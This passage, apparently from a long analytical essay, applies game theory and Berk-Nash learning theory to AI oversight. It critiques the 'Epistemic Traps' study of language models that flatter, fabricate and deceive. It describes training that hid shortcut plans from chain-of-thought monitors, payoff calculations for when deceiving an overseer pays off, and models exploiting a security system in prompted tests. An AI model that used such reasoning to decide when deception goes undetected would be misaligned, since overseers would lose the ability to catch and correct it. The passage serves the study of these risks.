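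Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. The figures don't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training could have removed the words without giving it that aim. An overseer looking for a warning in the text would miss it whether or not the model meant to hide it.

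Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer in the checking game missed any plan to act that the reasoning didn't mention, and that the shares were the same as in Google's run. The chance of noticing would fall from about 89% to 64%. A misaligned agent that knew this and otherwise expected trust would still ask, because 64% is above the 50% threshold. But its expected payoff from acting would rise from about −0.55 to 0.46, and a further fall of 14 percentage points in the chance of noticing would make acting worthwhile.

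Models may also differ in how much they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow an overseer to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, some faster than they had expected.

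An overseer that reads a plan to act can check the run in which it appears, or penalise the plan in training so that similar plans appear less often. Checking gives a misaligned agent a reason to ask if the agent expects to be checked. Penalising the plan may remove only its written sign, as in Google's run, and then the overseer no longer knows which runs to check.

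## Beliefs formed by training

Training can change what an agent expects of its overseer, just as penalising a written plan can change what the agent writes. Most of the results so far take the agent's beliefs as given or restrict them from outside. But a trained agent gets some of its expectations from what happened in training when it asked and when it acted, and this experience may or may not lead it to rationalisable behaviour.

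An agent's experience also depends on its own actions. In the checking game, asking gives a payoff of 1 whether the overseer checks or trusts, so a misaligned agent that always asks learns nothing from its payoffs about how often overseers check. If strict overseers trained it to expect a check, it may keep asking long after a more trusting overseer has taken over.

### Learning from the wrong models

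In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) study learners whose possible models of the world may all be wrong. If they all are, a learner can't arrive at the truth, but it can settle on the models that best fit its data. Since the learner's own actions produce that data, Esponda and Pouzo ask which actions can keep producing evidence that supports taking them.

In the simplest case, a single agent repeatedly chooses an action a and sees an outcome y. The outcome's true probability is Q(y | a), and each model θ that the agent can consider gives its own probability, Qθ(y | a). The usual measure of the misfit between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

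D(a, θ) = Σ Q(y | a) × ln[Q(y | a) ÷ Qθ(y | a)]

The misfit is zero if the model gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. If the agent takes action a a share π(a) of the time, the best-fit set contains the models with the lowest average misfit:

Θ*(π) = the models θ that minimise Σ π(a) × D(a, θ)

A model's errors about actions that the agent never takes don't count against it.

The best-response operator Γ maps a set of actions S to the actions that experience with S could justify. An action is in Γ(S) if, for some mixture π of actions in S, it has the highest expected payoff under some belief over the models in Θ*(π). The set S is self-justifying if Γ(S) contains every action in S. An action is Berk-Nash rationalisable if it belongs to some self-justifying set.

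Repeated elimination finds these actions. It starts with the set A of all actions, computes Γ(A), then Γ(Γ(A)), and so on, and keeps the actions that survive every round. Each round removes the actions that no data from the remaining actions could justify, which is a different criterion from the one used in elimination under common belief in rationality.

An action a that justifies itself, meaning that a is in Γ({a}), is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). Their newer concept, Berk-Nash rationalisability, also covers behaviour that never converges. They prove that, with probability one, every action the agent takes or approaches infinitely often is Berk-Nash rationalisable. If only one action is rationalisable, the agent's behaviour converges to it.

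The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs come to concentrate on the best-fit models and that its choices become optimal given those beliefs. Its converse is false, since an action can be Berk-Nash rationalisable even though no learner would keep taking it.

### Flattery in numbers

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive. In its model of flattery, a user says something false and the agent either agrees (flattery) or corrects the user (honesty). The agent wants the user's approval, which it gets with probability s for flattery and h for honesty.

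The agent's mistake is to treat agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. It assumes that if flattery wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. If the agent flatters a share π of the time, its best-fitting estimate is:

θ* = π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − h)

It flatters when θ* is above ½ and is honest when θ* is below ½.

Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones. An agent that always flatters estimates θ at 0.6 and infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps flattering. An agent that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. The dividing line is at π = 75%, where θ* = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = ½.

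| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Is honest |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Flatters |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Either, depending on where it starts |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Keeps switching |

In the last row, an agent that always flatters estimates θ at 0.2 and switches to honesty. If it is then always honest, its estimate rises to 0.6 and it switches back to flattery. Honesty is the only rationalisable action when h is above ½ and s is below ½. Rewarding honesty more than flattery isn't enough to ensure this, as the third and fourth rows show.

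Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists in the fourth row, but they consider only equilibria in which the agent always takes the same action. A learner that remembered everything would end up flattering about 25% of the time, because at that share both actions seem to win approval half the time. This mixture is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto show that, under a condition on what the data can reveal, action frequencies can converge only to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even if the actions themselves never settle.

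An agent in that position would have good reason to doubt its model, because it expects 50% approval from each action but gets 20% from one and 40% from the other. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes beliefs that match everything the agent observes from beliefs that only fit the observations best among those the agent considers. A Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the second. Xu and colleagues describe their agents as trapped in a "self-confirming equilibrium", which is true of the constant flatterer in the third row, since it expects 60% approval and gets it. It isn't true of the switching agent, which keeps its model only because, in the theory, it can't consider another.

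The trap in the third row also doesn't depend on a wrong model. Suppose an agent could consider any pair of approval rates but had only ever flattered. It would know that flattery wins approval 60% of the time, but it could still believe that honesty wins approval only 10% of the time, since it has no data on honesty. Xu and colleagues compare their agent with one that always picks the action with the higher true approval rate, which they describe as having no misspecification, but that agent has correct beliefs as well as a correct range of models.

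*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) gives examples of the same problem. In one, the agent believes that the average outcome is a linear function of its action x, and its best action equals the slope of that line. If the average outcome is really 10 + 10x, an agent that believes it is 26 + 2x chooses x = 2. It expects an average of 30 and gets 30, so it has no reason to change its belief. Giving an agent better models therefore won't help unless it also tries enough different actions.

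The model of fabrication has the same formula and the same four patterns as the model of flattery, with different labels. The agent can give a fluent falsehood or a truthful but less polished answer, and it treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale.

### Deception and the chance of being caught

In the model of deception, the agent understands the payoffs but may be unable to believe the true chance of being caught. Honesty pays 10, successful deception pays 100 and failed deception costs 100. Deception is worth more than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below:

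(100 − 10) ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.45

Suppose the true chance of deception being caught is 80%. An agent that deceives will adopt the estimate closest to 80% that it can believe. If it can't believe the chance is above 10%, it settles on 10% and goes on deceiving however often it is caught. If it can't believe the chance is below 90%, it is always honest. If it can believe anything from 10% to 60%, both actions are Berk-Nash rationalisable, because an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk and might come to believe it is 10%.

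Xu and colleagues call this last case "brittle alignment". But the theorem doesn't imply that deception would persist. Each attempt gives the agent evidence about the risk. If a Bayesian learner kept deceiving and remembered every attempt, it would eventually estimate the risk at about 60%, which is above the threshold, and stop, so deception can keep returning only if the agent forgets earlier attempts.

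### Tests on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Newer models have since superseded all six. The researchers didn't train any of them. Each model made 50 choices in a row, and its "learning" consisted of reading a list of its last ten choices and their rewards.

In the flattery experiment, users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them. Xu and colleagues prompted it to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check the history for what earned rewards. They varied the two approval rates over a grid of 100 combinations, ran each combination ten times, and measured behaviour over roughly the last ten choices.

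The results broadly followed the table of approval rates. When users usually approved of honesty and seldom of flattery, the median rate of flattery was close to zero. In the opposite case, the models flattered almost all the time. Results varied widely when both approval rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

The deception experiment used the payoffs of 100, −100 and 10. The model could exploit a security system or report honestly, and the true chance of being caught ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Three different prompts set the model's beliefs:

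| What the prompt said about the risk | What the theory allows when the true risk is above 45% | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| It is below 10%, and you rarely update this belief | Exploiting only | Exploited nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught |
| Use the observed frequency, but keep it between 10% and 60% | Either | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop above 45% |
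| It is above 90% | Reporting only | Almost never exploited, even when there was no risk |

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and not on the real risk. But the first prompt included an instruction to stay optimistic "even after failures", so a model that simply followed instructions would have behaved the same way. The third prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which changes the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. These runs show that a prompt can override ten rounds of feedback, but not that training produces agents with such fixed beliefs.

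The results for the second prompt may reflect the model's short memory. After ten honest choices in a row, the history contains no failed exploits, so the model has no evidence about the risk. It may then try an exploit again, whereas an agent that remembered its earlier failures would not.

### Simpler explanations

The flattery experiment is a better test, because its prompt didn't specify what the models should believe. But two of the four patterns don't distinguish the theory from ordinary learning, because an agent with accurate beliefs would also be honest when only honesty was well rewarded, and would flatter when only flattery was.

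The wide variation when both rates were high is ambiguous too. Xu and colleagues pool all such combinations, including some where honesty earns more and some where flattery does. An agent that always learned whichever earned more would be honest in the first group and flatter in the second, so the pooled results would vary widely even if no agent got stuck. The informative cases are those where the model flatters even though honesty earns more. Xu and colleagues say that models often became locked in to flattery, but the pooled figures can't show how often this happened when honesty earned more.

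Frequent switching when both rates were low is harder to explain by accurate learning, but it doesn't require the mistake about agreement and honesty. An agent could instead estimate the two approval rates separately, assume 50% for any option it hasn't tried in the last ten rounds, and always pick the option with the higher estimate. Such an agent stays with whichever option it tries first when both rates are high. When both are low, it abandons each option after some failures and returns to it once those failures are more than ten rounds old. This agent shows the same four patterns, with boundaries at the same values.

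Other research gives some support to this kind of explanation. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models often exploit an option they know to be rewarding and explore too little. This could lock them into that option even if they do not confuse agreement with honesty.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports less switching in a test where two options with neutral labels each paid out about 25% of the time. At the strictest sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The models almost always chose the option labelled X first and then stayed with it. Both the theory and the simple agent would predict frequent switching in this test if they applied to it, so the switching that Xu and colleagues found probably depends on details of their task or prompt.

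A different history would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a model saw eight flattering answers, six of them approved, and two honest answers, both approved. An agent that treats agreement and honesty as opposites would count only the six approved flattering answers as evidence that the overseer favours agreement. It would estimate θ at 6/10 and flatter. An agent that estimates the two approval rates separately would compare 75% for flattery with 100% for honesty and be honest. One could also ask the model for both approval rates and check whether they add up to one. Xu and colleagues recorded the models' choices but not their beliefs.

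The short memory also makes the experiment differ from the theorem, which describes behaviour once beliefs have settled. If users approve of 60% of flattering answers, there is about a 17% chance that they will approve of fewer than five of any ten. An agent with the assumed model would then switch to honest answers, and if users approved of 80% of those, it would probably keep giving them. An agent that remembers only ten rounds could therefore easily escape a trap that is permanent in theory.

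To connect the two, Xu and colleagues treat reading the history as Bayesian updating. The evidence for this is mixed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites studies in which the order of the evidence and its position in the prompt affected models' conclusions, although neither should matter to a Bayesian when the order carries no information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that models violate the martingale property, under which a Bayesian can't expect its own prediction to drift in a particular direction. The paper also proposes a procedure that makes models' predictions more coherent, but Xu and colleagues used ordinary prompts.

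### Restricting what an agent can believe

Xu and colleagues propose "Subjective Model Engineering", which means designing an agent so that it can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. In the deception model, this means making it impossible for the agent to believe that the chance of being caught is below the threshold. They suggest three methods:

- A separate risk-assessment module could have a fixed minimum for the risks it reports.
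- Developers could include more examples of failure and caution in the training data.
- Researchers could find the part of the network that represents the chance of detection and disable its ability to represent low values.

None of these was part of the experiments, which changed only the prompt.

The right minimum depends on the payoffs. If successful deception were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 990 ÷ 1,100 = 0.9, and at 10,000 it would be about 0.99. A minimum high enough for every case would make the agent treat detection as almost certain. The module would also have to recognise which actions count as deception, because if it applied the same minimum to the risks of ordinary work, the agent would refuse much of what its overseer wanted.

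A module that reports only high risks might not constrain the rest of the system for long. Suppose it reported 50% for safe opportunities to deceive and 90% for dangerous ones. If training rewarded the planning module for payoffs, that module could learn to treat a report of 50% as a sign of little danger. The system as a whole would then act as if the risk were low, even though the first module still couldn't report a low risk.

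Training data can lead an agent to consider something unlikely without ruling it out. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 99% chance that overseers catch 90% of deceptions and a 1% chance that they catch only 10%. Each deception it sees go undetected is nine times as likely if overseers are lax. After three, the odds are 729 to 99 in favour of lax overseers, and the agent puts the chance of being caught at about 20%. A cautious agent wouldn't test its overseers by deceiving them, but it might read about other agents whose deceptions went undetected.

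The third method depends on finding a part of the network that corresponds to this one belief. Xu and colleagues suggest using the method if such circuits can be identified, but they don't identify one.

The remedy of narrowing the agent's beliefs also conflicts with the diagnosis in the flattery model, where the agent goes wrong because it can't consider that users might like both agreement and honesty. It needs a wider range of beliefs and some experience of both actions. Narrowing its beliefs further would help only if the designer already knew which belief was safe.

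### When the other side is learning too

None of these models involves a belief that the overseer is rational, because each treats the overseer as a fixed probability of approval or detection, with no preferences or expectations. "Rationalisable" therefore means something different here. A misaligned agent that knows its overseer is diligent, and believes the overseer is rational, can work out on its first run that it should ask. A Berk-Nash learner might have to be caught several times before concluding the same, and one that can't believe detection is likely would never do so.

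Treating the overseer as fixed is a mistake if the overseer adapts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that an agent can treat others as part of its environment only while they stay the same. An example is matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When each player responds to the other's past frequencies, both keep switching between heads and tails, in longer and longer runs, but after 20,000 rounds each had chosen heads about 50.25% of the time. A misaligned agent and a busy overseer respond to each other in a similar way, so a long record could make the overall rate of checking predictable but not the next choice.

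Esponda and Pouzo extend their theory to games in which all the players learn. If the players have correct models, every Berk-Nash rationalisable action is rationalisable in the ordinary sense (with correlated beliefs allowed), and in two-player games the two sets are the same. Learning from experience can therefore lead an agent and its overseer to the choices that common belief in rationality allows, even if neither thinks about the other's reasoning. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a related proposal for language models, in which an agent infers its opponent's strategy from the record of a repeated game.

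Garrido-Merchán argues that an agent that learns only from its own rewards, as many do, can discover the first round of elimination but no later one. Its rewards are enough for it to learn that a strictly dominated action is a bad choice. The second round, however, depends on the other player having carried out the first, which Garrido-Merchán describes as information about the other's reasoning.

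Garrido-Merchán's example doesn't show this. Each player in the game has three choices, and one player always does best with the first row and the other with the last column. Each can discover its best choice from its own rewards, so the first round already solves the game.

The claim is also too strong as a description of what learners end up doing. In the larger checking game, an agent that learns from reward stops stalling. Auditing is then no longer worthwhile, so an overseer that learns from reward eventually stops auditing. It can do this without understanding why the agent changed, but only after the agent has changed. An overseer that reasoned about the agent's incentives could stop auditing before seeing a single run.

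Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, prove that players can carry out every round of elimination in this way when each sees only noisy payoffs from its own choices. They illustrate this with George Akerlof's market for used cars. Cars are equally likely to be worth $1,000, $500 or nothing to a buyer, who can't tell them apart, so no buyer should pay more than the average of $500. Owners of the best cars value them at $800, so they leave the market. The remaining cars are worth $250 on average, so buyers stop paying more than that, and owners of the middling cars, who value them at $400, leave too. Buyers who learned only from their purchases could reach the same result one step at a time.

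Later rounds can be very slow, however. Wu and colleagues prove that many standard learning algorithms need exponentially many repetitions in some games, because accumulated experience slows each new round of elimination. Suppose the agent in the larger checking game stalled in 50 of its first 100 runs and acted in the other 50. Over those 100 runs, the overseer would have earned 150 by always auditing and 100 by always checking. If the agent then never stalls again, an overseer that weighs all its experience equally needs another 50 runs before the two totals are equal. With many rounds of elimination, each delay can add to the history that later experience must outweigh.

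The number of rounds is not the obstacle. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) notes that N players with A actions each need at most N(A − 1) rounds of elimination, since every round removes at least one action and each player always keeps at least one. For the larger checking game this bound is four rounds, and the game needs only two.

Wu and colleagues' solution is an algorithm that discounts old rewards at a carefully chosen rate. If every player uses it, they eliminate all the iteratively dominated actions in a number of repetitions that grows only polynomially. The guarantee doesn't cover an AI agent learning alongside a human overseer, because the human doesn't follow this algorithm.
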